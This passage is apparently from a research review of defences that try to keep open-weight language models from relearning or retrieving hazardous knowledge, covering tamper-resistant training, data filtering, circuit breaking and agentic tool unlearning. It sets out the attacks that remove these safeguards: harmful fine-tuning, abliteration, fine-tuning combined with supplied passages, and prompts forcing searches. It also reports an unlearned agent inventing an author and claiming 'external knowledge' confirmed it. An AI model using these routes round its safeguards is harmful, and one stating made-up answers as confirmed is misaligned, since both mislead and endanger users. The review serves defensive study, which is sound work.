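TAR takes a lot of compute because every adjustment requires a simulated attack, and it seems to damage the model. Kuo and colleagues found that an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 68.0% on a broad test of knowledge before TAR and 47.4% afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was compute-intensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

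Other methods let the attacker remove the safeguards but damage the model in the process. SEAM, for example, arranges the weights so that any adjustment that improves harmful answers makes harmless ones worse. An attacker who persists should end up with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests but is too degraded to give useful answers.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and found that each makes narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some assume that the attacker will change the weights or activations only slightly. Others simulate only a short attack or depend on a trained link between harmful and harmless behaviour. Nothing maintains these conditions after release, so an attacker who keeps training the model can break them.

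### Claims of resistance and independent tests

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, whereas independent tests put the best methods at around several hundred steps. Part of this gap arises because the first figure counts examples and the second counts steps. With 8 examples in a batch, 300 steps use 2,400 examples. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison as if both figures were steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

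Other evidence shows that the early claims were too generous. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi and colleagues retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, and found that changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the fine-tuning data overturned the original conclusions. A defence that fails when an attack is rerun with a different seed offers little protection, because an attacker can try many seeds.

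Rosati and colleagues ran one attack on many defended versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, varying the size of each training step. The table shows each model's results at the step size where it recovered fastest. RMU, like NPO, is an unlearning method.

| Model | Score before the attack | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48% | 10 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | 23 |
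| NPO | 28% | 40 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 |

TAR lasted 66 steps, nearly three times as long as circuit breaking, but that is still a very short attack. In the setting with the smallest adjustments, TAR's score had barely changed after 510 steps, at 31%. A study that tested only that setting could truthfully report resistance to hundreds of steps, but an attacker would switch to a faster setting.

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether six defences survive prolonged fine-tuning. They applied each defence to four open-weight models and fine-tuned every defended model for 3,375 steps at each of three speeds. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. All 72 attacks left the model more harmful than it had been at release, by 0.37 on average. On one Llama model at the fastest speed, all six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended version reached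 0.528.

The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because the smallest increase was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored only 43% on general questions, compared with 66% for the undefended version. On another model, VAA limited the rise in harmfulness and the attack cut the general score from 46% to 26%, so the attacker gained little. Each attack ran only once, and TAR was not among the six defences. The results still support the argument that resistance at one budget is weak evidence of resistance at a larger one.

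### TamperBench

Inconsistent testing led Hossain and colleagues to build TamperBench, a common set of attacks, defences and measurements. This is the study of 21 open-weight models that the University of Waterloo publicised. The models had up to 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were defended versions of one Llama model. For those protected with circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR, the researchers used weights released by the defences' developers.

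The researchers used nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 configurations of each on every model. They discarded configurations that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth, then picked the one that produced the most harmful answers from the rest. Without this limit, some attacks would have looked more successful than they were. The most harmful configuration for one Qwen model cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

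Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective kind of attack averaged 0.84 across all models, only slightly more than the 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful examples, so an attacker did not need a sophisticated method. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards, but by less.

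Only two of the five defended versions did noticeably better than the original. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 compared with 0.35, but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. An attacker would therefore do better to start with the undefended model. The 10% limit also applies to each model's own starting score, so an attack on the TAR model could count as a success while preserving very little ability.

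Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied each of seven defences to three models. With four of the defences, the average result of deliberate attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended result on both models that had gone through full post-training. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and attackers still reached at least 0.70. TAR again helped slightly, but on only one of the three models.

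The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% of the examples harmful. A version of the defence Booster tuned against this attack cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against full-strength fine-tuning. This suggests a more modest use for such defences, helping honest developers avoid accidentally damaging a model's safeguards.

Larger models were no harder to corrupt. After the same kind of harmful fine-tuning, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version, and a 32-billion Qwen model scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller one. TamperBench's results concern refusals, though, so they don't show what happens to a model that would be willing to help but doesn't know how.

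### Protecting refusals against another kind of tampering

Kuo and colleagues found that some defences against fine-tuning leave harmful knowledge reachable without any fine-tuning. They propose an addition called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). "Abliteration" means removing an internal signal associated with refusal. Yu and colleagues tested "uncensored" models that other people had modified in this way.

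Like TAR, ART simulates an attack during training, but the attack is this removal rather than fine-tuning. It makes a temporary copy of the model without the signal, measures how readily the copy produces harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights so that such a copy produces them less readily. A second loss term preserves the responses the developer wants to keep. Developers can add ART to other defences.

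On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART reduced the success rate of the attack it simulates from 93% to 49%. When added to TAR, it reduced the rate from 76% to 55%. With ART alone, the model wrongly refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none, but adding ART to TAR cut wrongful refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

ART does not replace protection against fine-tuning. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, fine-tuning attacks succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining TAR and ART lowered that to 43%, and lowered the success of the simulated attack from 99% to 67%. Both rates are still far too high for anyone to rely on the defence. Kuo and colleagues conclude that secure open-weight models will need defences that remove harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal.

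### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages to try to keep the model from ever acquiring the hazardous knowledge. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then checked every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks.

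The remaining documents went to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled texts to recognise hazardous material. If the filter were meant to remove instructions for magic tricks, for example, the list might include "palm" and "sleight". An article on palm trees would contain one of these words and pass. A review of a magic show and a tutorial might each contain two, and the classifier would have to keep the review and remove the tutorial. Because so few documents reached the classifier, it used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

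The researchers trained each of their 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier to choose more precisely. For another model, they used the classifier in the final phase of training, when developers concentrate on high-quality material. This cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The researchers saw no loss of ability from filtering on tests of unrelated subjects.

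O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on documents about the hazardous subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. They report an improvement over existing post-training methods of more than a factor of ten. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped against some attacks on prompts and activations, but added little or no resistance to fine-tuning.

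### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes an explanation for why post-training methods are weak. On this account, safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses an ability without removing it, so further fine-tuning only has to remove the wrapper to restore the ability.

Suppose one model learned a thousand magic tricks and was then trained to suppress them, while another never saw a book on magic. An attacker fine-tunes both on explanations of twenty tricks. The first model may start explaining all thousand, because the twenty examples taught it to use what it already knew. The second has learned at most twenty tricks and perhaps some general principles of magic, so the attacker has to find explanations of the other tricks to teach it the rest.

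O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Models protected by circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge of the hazardous subject, while models trained on filtered data did not improve. The circuit-broken models could hardly have learned so much about the subject from unrelated articles, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights. This is the clearest evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, whereas filtering had kept the models from learning it.

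The difference also changes what an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. The creators of the research documents and test questions used in these experiments reported spending over $200,000 on them, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But nobody knows how much material an attacker needs, or how good it has to be. An attacker who has suitable documents may not need to fine-tune, because filtered models can use information placed in their context.

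### Making the missing knowledge harder to learn

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether teaching filtered models falsehoods about the hazardous subject would be a better defence than leaving them ignorant of it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents on the subject with wrong information, then added the rewritten documents to the final phase of training. The false documents seemed to slow later learning slightly, but often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the field's vocabulary to guess multiple-choice answers better.

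Glarou and Jaggi had more success with active suppression. They removed medical documents, a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, from a training set of educational web pages. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The experiment supports a suggestion by Casper and colleagues that training a model to resist tampering might work better during pretraining than afterwards.

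The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents.

| Weights | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
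| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the required fine-tuning more than twentyfold compared with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model. RMU, applied after pretraining, added much less. Suppression did little damage to general ability, though somewhat more to biology, the subject closest to medicine.

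The absolute numbers are less encouraging, because 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the largest model was originally trained on. An attacker could easily supply that much text if it were available.

### Conflicting measurements of filtered models

Filtering alone looks very weak by Glarou and Jaggi's measure. Their largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens to catch up, whereas the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 305 million. Much of this difference probably comes from what each study measured. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well models predicted the next word of medical papers. This depends partly on medical facts, but also on common phrases and the usual structure of a paper, which a model can learn from a few examples. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required particular facts.

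Glarou and Jaggi's own results show that a model's ability to predict medical text can differ from its ability to answer medical questions. Long after the suppressed models could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered ones, they still did worse on medical questions than models with filtering alone. The unfiltered models were also small and can't have known much medicine, so matching them did not require much medical knowledge. The number of tokens needed to match the unfiltered model is useful for comparing defences within this study, but it does not show how soon an attacker would have a competent medical assistant.

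Rosati and colleagues tested the heavily filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues, and it passed 60% after about 126 steps in the fastest setting. It lasted longer than any of the post-training methods in the table of Llama models, but fell far short of 10,000 steps. In the next fastest setting, it had reached only 48% after 510 steps.

This result is difficult to interpret for two reasons. First, Rosati and colleagues report scores on the public benchmark, where guessing tricks can raise a model's score. The filtered model already scored 41% before the attack, so some of its later gain may also have come from better guessing. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Second, the test may exaggerate the filter's strength. Even the unfiltered version of this model did not learn at the gentler settings, so the model may have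 been slow to fine-tune for reasons unrelated to filtering.

Filtering lasted longer than circuit breaking in both studies, but the studies differ on how long it lasted. A fair comparison would fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered versions on the same documents, at several speeds, and score both on questions that are hard to guess.

### Where filtering has not worked

Filtering training data seems to be better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data, and a few examples in the prompt could also induce unwanted behaviour.

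O'Brien and colleagues suggest that harmful behaviour often requires no precise knowledge. A model trained on text without insults still learns the words for stupidity and ugliness, and a few examples are enough to teach it to combine them. The method of a particular magic trick, however, may appear in only a handful of documents, and without them a model has little to learn it from. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits the results so far. It also implies that filtering can't replace refusal training, because complying with a request is a behaviour.

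Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out a whole scientific field can produce a durable safeguard, but that filtering out a narrow topic may not. A model may be able to rebuild a narrow topic from the rest of the field, as with the tiger example in *UnUnlearning*. Removing the whole field deprives honest users of more knowledge, especially in subjects such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need many of the same facts.

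The most troubling failure of filtering involves OpenAI's gpt-oss models, where Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective, citing a fine-tuning study by Wallace and colleagues. Unlike the models of O'Brien and colleagues, gpt-oss is a widely used commercial product, so its failure may be better evidence of how filtering would work in practice. But Casper and colleagues also note that developers' reports often omit how much data a filter removed and how much computing it used. The filter for gpt-oss may have been too narrow or missed too many documents, which a better filter could address. Alternatively, a more capable model may be able to reconstruct what the filter removed, which would limit what any filter could do.

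### How far the results extend to larger models

The experiments that support filtering used models much less capable than commercial ones. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model answered half the questions on the public benchmark correctly. The questions test knowledge of harmless facts related to the hazardous subject, which is only a small part of being able to do harm. The researchers used the best attacks they could devise, but a better attack might succeed sooner.

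Filtering could become either more or less effective as models grow. Larger models usually learn more from each document, so the few documents that a filter misses could teach them more. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that even early language models sometimes seemed to know things that were absent from their training data. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, however, the advantage of suppression grew with model size, which suggests that size can also help a defence, at least up to a billion weights.

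Glarou and Jaggi's models were smaller than those of O'Brien and colleagues, and developers of large models have published little that would settle the question. Most leading companies already do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers' reports they reviewed gave precise details of what the filter removed and how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before training, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. For now, the main public evidence about filtering in a large commercial model is the failure in gpt-oss. Without details of its filter, other developers can't tell whether to build a better one or look for a different defence.

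## Training models not to retrieve or use harmful material

Even a thorough data filter doesn't stop a model from using a passage that someone puts in its prompt. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by training the model to mishandle passages on a forbidden subject or not to look for them. Such training could in principle protect an open-weight model from a tool-augmentation attack, if it also survived fine-tuning.

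### Circuit breaking with the passage supplied

O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, with and without latent adversarial training, and gave them the open-book test, in which the model can read an abstract that contains the answer. Filtering alone had hardly helped on this test, but the models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions.

Circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing of text on a subject, wherever the text comes from. A model trained this way on magic tricks should fail to follow a tutorial pasted into its prompt, just as it should fail to recall a trick from memory.

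The researchers then tried the combined attack, fine-tuning the models before supplying the abstracts. No model withstood it, not even those with both filtering and circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues had presented the pairing of filtering and circuit breaking as defence in depth, also known as the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection has holes and a threat gets through only where the holes line up. The combined attack gets through both layers, because the abstract supplies the facts that filtering kept out of the weights and fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking. The filtered models' long resistance to fine-tuning doesn't help, since the attacker doesn't need fine-tuning to teach the subject.

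### Why reading may be easier to restore than knowledge

Restoring a model's ability to read about a subject probably takes less retraining than teaching it the subject. This is an inference from other results, as the combined attack shows only that the defences failed.

The two tasks differ in how much training has to add to the weights. A model that never learned about magic has to be taught each trick more or less separately. If it is given a page explaining each trick, it only needs the skill of finding the relevant words, which it already uses on every other subject. Circuit breaking may have disrupted that skill only for magic. If so, restoring it on a few pages might restore it on every page about magic.

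Several experiments support parts of this argument. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text is enough to undo circuit breaking. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar weakness in RMU, which, like circuit breaking, works by disrupting activations. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the abilities that RMU had suppressed.

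*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) offers evidence that a model can lose its knowledge of a subject and keep its ability to read about it. RMU left a model almost unable to answer questions from a passage that stated the answer word for word. The researchers regarded this as a defect and changed the unlearning so that the model could use the passage again but still failed without it. The repaired model could also use paraphrased passages and passages that required simple reasoning to find the answer. Because the researchers made this change during unlearning, their result doesn't show how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore the ability afterwards.

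This inference is open to some doubt because the models in the Wikipedia and ten-example experiments had learned the subject before the safeguard suppressed it. Fine-tuning may therefore have uncovered old knowledge, and a filtered model has little of that to uncover. However, filtered models without circuit breaking could read the abstracts well, so they must have had the necessary skill. Researchers could test the inference directly by fine-tuning a filtered, circuit-broken model in stages and testing it at each stage with and without the abstracts. If the inference is right, the score with the abstracts should recover well before the score without them.

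### Unlearning a tool and unlearning what it can find

Circuit breaking takes effect once a text is in the model's context. Chen and colleagues also tried to change an earlier step, in which the agent decides whether to search and what to search for. They call this method agentic tool unlearning, which is easy to confuse with earlier work on tool unlearning.

ToolDelete, a method that Cheng and Amiri published in 2025, makes a model forget how to use a particular tool. For example, a model could forget how to operate a calendar program but still be able to look up anything on the web. Chen and colleagues instead want the model to remain good at searching but not use search to recover one forgotten subject. They mention another earlier method, Agentic Unlearning, which removes information from a model's weights and from the memory an agent keeps between tasks. Neither ToolDelete nor Agentic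 Unlearning addresses facts that are still on public websites.

Making a model forget its search tool would block some recovery, but every user would lose search for every purpose. It also might not stop a determined deployer, who could attach a different search tool and explain in the instructions how to use it.

### How the second stage works

The method of Chen and colleagues has two stages. The first is ordinary unlearning, with NPO in most of their experiments. In the second, the unlearned model practises as an agent in a simulated environment with web search, databases and other tools. A separate language model reads each complete trajectory, including the tool calls and their results, and gives it one score. For questions about the forgotten subject, the scores are:

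| Reward | What happened in the trajectory |
|---|---|
| +1.0 | The model refused or gave an uninformative reply, without revealing the answer |
| +0.3 | The reply was ambiguous but did not clearly reveal the answer |
| −0.5 | The model used tools in a risky way or went looking for the answer, but exposed nothing |
| −1.0 | Information about the target appeared somewhere in the trajectory |
| −2.0 | The final reply stated or paraphrased the answer |

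A model trained only on these rewards could earn the maximum by refusing everything. Chen and colleagues therefore mix in questions on related people or books, on general subjects, and on tools unrelated to the forgotten material. For these, a correct and helpful answer earns +1.0, and an unnecessary refusal or a serious fabrication earns −1.0.

The training compares several attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

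Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting far from its first-stage version.

Chen and colleagues use four attempts per question. One of their questions asks who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, a collection that influenced Stephen King. The answer is H. P. Lovecraft. Suppose the four attempts go as follows:

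| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Says it doesn't know | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Searches for the author and finds nothing | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Finds Lovecraft's name but doesn't repeat it | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Answers "H. P. Lovecraft" | −2.0 | −1.1 |

The mean reward is (1.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 − 2.0) ÷ 4 = −0.625, and the sample standard deviation is 1.25. The first attempt's advantage is (1.0 + 0.625) ÷ 1.25 = 1.3. The second attempt is slightly reinforced despite its negative reward, because that reward is above the group's average. The second and third attempts may have begun with the same search, but they earn different rewards because of what the tool returned, which the model doesn't control.

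If all four attempts revealed the answer, each would earn −2.0 and have an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question. To avoid this in the RWKU experiments, Chen and colleagues try to ensure that each group contains at least two safe answers and at least two attempts that use no tools.

### Forget scores before and after

The second stage lowered the forget score in all five combinations of test and model. The last column shows the share of the increase from tools that this stage removed. For the largest model, this is (86.0 − 33.8) ÷ (86.0 − 28.3), or about 90%.

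| Test and model | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools | After second stage, with tools | Share of tools' effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 | 90% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 | 88% |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 | 76% |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 | 70% |
| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 | 46% |

These are large reductions, especially on questions about famous people. The method did worst with the 7-billion-parameter model on the Harry Potter questions. Even after both stages, that model revealed more with tools than the original had from memory (a score of 17.7).

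Most of what the 4-billion-weight model still revealed on RWKU seems to have come from its weights. With its tools switched off, it averaged 45.1 after the second stage, only 2.4 points less than with them. Its score with tools fell from 48.2 to 12.5 on fill-in-the-blank questions, but only from 78.3 to 58.3 on direct questions, which are presumably what a person trying to recover a fact would ask. The 58.3 is still more than twice the 27.5 that the unlearned model scored without tools.

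The model used its tools on 76.6% of the forget questions before the second stage and on 63.6% afterwards, so less tool use doesn't explain most of these reductions. In many cases the model must have searched and then failed to find or report the answer.

Two examples from the paper show what this can look like. Asked where King was born, without a first name, the unlearned agent answered correctly before the second stage. After that stage, it ran a search that returned information about thriller films, then asked which King the user meant. For the question about *The Lurking Fear*, it searched a film database, found nothing about the book and named another horror writer, Ramsey Campbell. It added that "external knowledge" confirmed the answer.

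The forget score treats the false answer as a complete success because the reply contains none of the correct words. The reward table penalises fabrication on other questions but has no entry for a confident falsehood on a forgotten subject. A low score can therefore mean that the model held back, searched badly or made something up. The difference may not matter much to a developer who only wants to keep the answer from an attacker, but it matters to an honest user who believes the reply.

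The results also depend heavily on the model that awards the scores. With a 7-billion-weight judge, the forget score of the 4-billion-weight model fell to 47.5. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with a newer 8-billion-weight judge, it fell only to 60.0. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on fixed refusals did equally well, at 59.9, and took about half as long. The 7-billion-weight judge agreed best with two human annotators, giving exactly the same score in 64% of 72 trajectories and a score of the same sign in 83%. Judging whether a trajectory exposes a celebrity's birthplace is fairly easy, but judging would be harder for a technical subject, where a reply can help an attacker without stating any one forbidden fact.

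### New tools, new questions and forced searches

Deployers will rarely use the same tools that the developer used in training. In the test with replacement search tools, the second stage lowered the 4-billion-weight model's score from 64.0 to 46.7 without retraining on the new tools, almost the same result as with the original ones. So the model hadn't just learned to avoid tools with particular names. But the replacements did similar jobs, and Chen and colleagues warn that the training may not carry over to tools that return longer documents or richer evidence.

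The model also kept most of its ability to use tools for other purposes. On 40 tasks with four kinds of tool not seen in training, including an airline-booking system and a spreadsheet program, it succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the unlearned model, a difference of two tasks. These results don't show whether the model could still do research on subjects close to the forgotten one.

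There is less evidence that the training carries over to new questions. Chen and colleagues took 47 questions about Stephen King, trained on 28 of them and tested on the other 19. The forget score on the new questions fell from 52.6 to 36.8, or three fewer correct answers. They describe no such split for their main experiments, so the evidence on new questions depends heavily on this small test. A developer protecting a hazardous subject could not list every question in advance, so the training would have to work on questions it did not include.

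In the paper's hardest tests, Chen and colleagues forced the agent to use its tools by adding one of five instructions to each question. Some instructions required the agent to search, and others required it to repeat what it found. All five raised tool use on forget questions to 100%.

| Instruction | Unlearned model | After second stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Search before answering | 89.9 | 59.6 |
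| Treat a search as a required check | 78.7 | 44.3 |
| Name the subject in the search | 80.6 | 50.6 |
| Copy the tool's output exactly | 71.1 | 57.7 |
| Repeat the search results verbatim | 62.2 | 40.6 |

The second stage helped in every row, but an attacker can try all five instructions and keep the one that works best. With the most effective one, the defended model scored 59.6, slightly above the 57.7 the original model scored from memory before any unlearning. A developer with no harmful intent might also tell an agent to search before it answers.

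The defence was also weak against an order to copy the tool's output, which raised the defended model's score by 10.2 points but the unlearned model's by only 2.5. The second stage had apparently taught the model to withhold what it found, and the order partly overrode that. None of the tests pasted the relevant passage into the question, which would remove the need to search. The copying result suggests that this attack might work quite well, but it would take an open-book test to find out.

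### What honest users would lose

A model that can't read about a hazardous subject is of little use to people with good reasons to study it, such as students and vaccine researchers. The open-book test measures this loss directly, because O'Brien and colleagues took its abstracts from real and fairly harmless biology papers. The circuit-broken models' low scores count as a success for the safeguard, but they also mean the models couldn't answer easy questions about published research. Circuit breaking had only minor effects on tests of general ability, but those tests would barely detect a loss that falls mostly on specialists.

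*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* treats the same behaviour as a fault, which it is for some other purposes. For example, a company that unlearns a person's outdated details may still want its model to use a current document about that person. The repair in that paper and the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* therefore have opposite aims, and a developer has to choose between them for each subject.

Unlearning can also worsen a model's answers outside the intended subject. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, words from the forget set can become triggers that degrade the model's answers even to harmless questions. A model made to forget coin tricks might then give a poor answer about what an old coin is worth. Chen and colleagues checked for something similar by asking about people and facts close to the forgotten ones. After the second stage, scores on this neighbouring material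 fell by between 1.6 and 6.1 points in four of the five combinations and rose by 5.0 points in the fifth. The drops are modest, but the hazardous parts of a science are much harder to separate from the rest of it than facts about one celebrity are from facts about another.

Some evidence from biology suggests that safety and usefulness need not conflict so directly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a test that scores models on both, using biological material at three levels of risk. The paper found that refusing too little and refusing too much do not trade off one for one, so a developer can make a model safer without making it refuse more harmless questions. But the test measures refusals, which can depend on what the user is asking for. Circuit breaking reacts to the subject of the text, so it has no obvious way to let a model summarise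 a paper's findings on vaccines while stopping it from explaining the same paper's methods to an attacker.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that providers give trusted users a separate database. The model would have to be able to read the documents in it, so a provider that did this would not want to use circuit breaking on the same subject. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose one boundary for every user, and the users most willing to remove it by fine-tuning may be the ones it was meant to restrict.

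### Looking for a defence that survives both attacks

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to show a defence that withstands both fine-tuning and retrieved text, so the gap that Casper and colleagues pointed out in March is still open.

Chen and colleagues' method is the most direct attempt to stop tool-mediated recovery, but they did not test whether the training survives further fine-tuning.

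There are reasons to suspect that the safeguard wouldn't last long. The second stage took 128 training steps in the main experiment and less than two hours on four consumer graphics cards, and it deliberately kept the model close to its first-stage version. Earlier post-training safeguards that made similarly limited changes have usually been removed quickly. Ordinary search-agent training might even undo this one by accident, because it rewards the persistent searching that the second stage penalises on forgotten subjects. A fairly small experiment could test these suspicions.

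Chen and colleagues suggest closing the remaining gap with more varied training, restrictions on the tools and monitoring for suspicious searches. The last two would be separate from the model's weights, so anyone deploying an open-weight model could leave them out.

Other recent work covers only one of the two threats or treats them separately. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) presents EASE, a method that suppresses material a model is meant to forget while the model is writing. It uses assistant models to adjust the main model's scores for each possible next word. The researchers tested EASE on 40 questions about invented authors, after supplying other true facts about the same author. One measure of leaked text was 0.005 when the facts came in a single prompt and 0.007 when they came over several turns of conversation. SimNPO, an unlearning method, did much worse over several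 turns. By another measure, it leaked slightly more than the original model, at 0.544 against 0.529.

The result is useful for a hosted model, although supplying related facts is a weaker test than supplying the answer. It offers much less protection for an open-weight model, because the suppression depends on the assistants running alongside the main model, and a deployer who holds the weights could run the main model without them.

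*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the right kind of test. It sets out three attacks on models that process both images and text and have undergone unlearning. One tries to revive forgotten knowledge through the context, another retrains the model on the forgotten kind of data, and the third retrains it on different but related data. But a defence can survive such attacks one at a time and still fail when an attacker combines them. The models with filtering and circuit breaking resisted fine-tuning when they had to answer from memory, and resisted the abstracts when nobody had fine-tuned them, but they failed against the two together.

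The method of Glarou and Jaggi, which suppresses a subject during pretraining, may be worth testing against the combined attack. A model that predicts medical text badly may also read it badly, which could protect against supplied passages. Unlike circuit breaking, suppression would act while the model's reading skills were still forming, so there might be no intact skill for a little fine-tuning to uncover. This is speculative, and the largest model in their experiments had only about a billion weights, which may be too few for a fair open-book test. The experiment would require training a larger model with suppression from the start, then fine-tuning it before giving it the passage.

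## How much harm a tool-equipped open model adds

An attacker gains from a tool-augmentation attack only if the model helps with something the attacker couldn't have managed without it. The harm a model adds also depends on how many people try. A simple formula separates the two:

added harm = (A₁ × p₁ − A₀ × p₀) × H

A₀ is the number of people who would attempt a harmful project without the model, and p₀ is the share of them who would succeed. A₁ and p₁ are the same quantities once the model is available, and H is the average harm per success. Uplift is p₁ − p₀.

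Suppose 100 people try to learn a difficult coin trick from the web and 10 succeed. A model then raises the success rate to 14% and makes the trick look easier, so another 50 people try. Of the 150 people now trying, 21 succeed. The number of successes has more than doubled, even though the success rate rose by only four percentage points.

### Why a search engine alone might do as well

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that p₁ is much higher than p₀ when the attack relies on search, since a person could use the search tool directly. This argument is most persuasive for a model trained on filtered data, which has little knowledge of its own on the subject, so nearly everything it can offer comes from pages the user could have read.

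The argument assumes that a person gets as much out of the tool as the model does. Suppose a beginner wants to know why seven bell-ringers keep going wrong at the same point. The web has the rules of their pattern, lists of common mistakes and arguments between experts, but no page about this band. With only a search engine, the beginner has to know what to search for, choose between conflicting advice, and apply the rules to this band's ringing. A model can attempt all of this and explain its answer in terms the beginner understands.

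Two studies from February 2026 help show how much this work matters, because both compared people who had only the internet with people who also had language models.

### Novices with and without models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use only ordinary web resources. Others could also use leading models of mid-2025, including Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had internet access but no models on three of the four tests with expert scores.

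The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these figures. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have been less than the novices had. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold gain on one test as the most extreme, so 4.16 is probably not a simple average of the gains on each test. But the control group had a search engine and did much worse, which is good evidence that search alone cannot replace a model on this kind of work.

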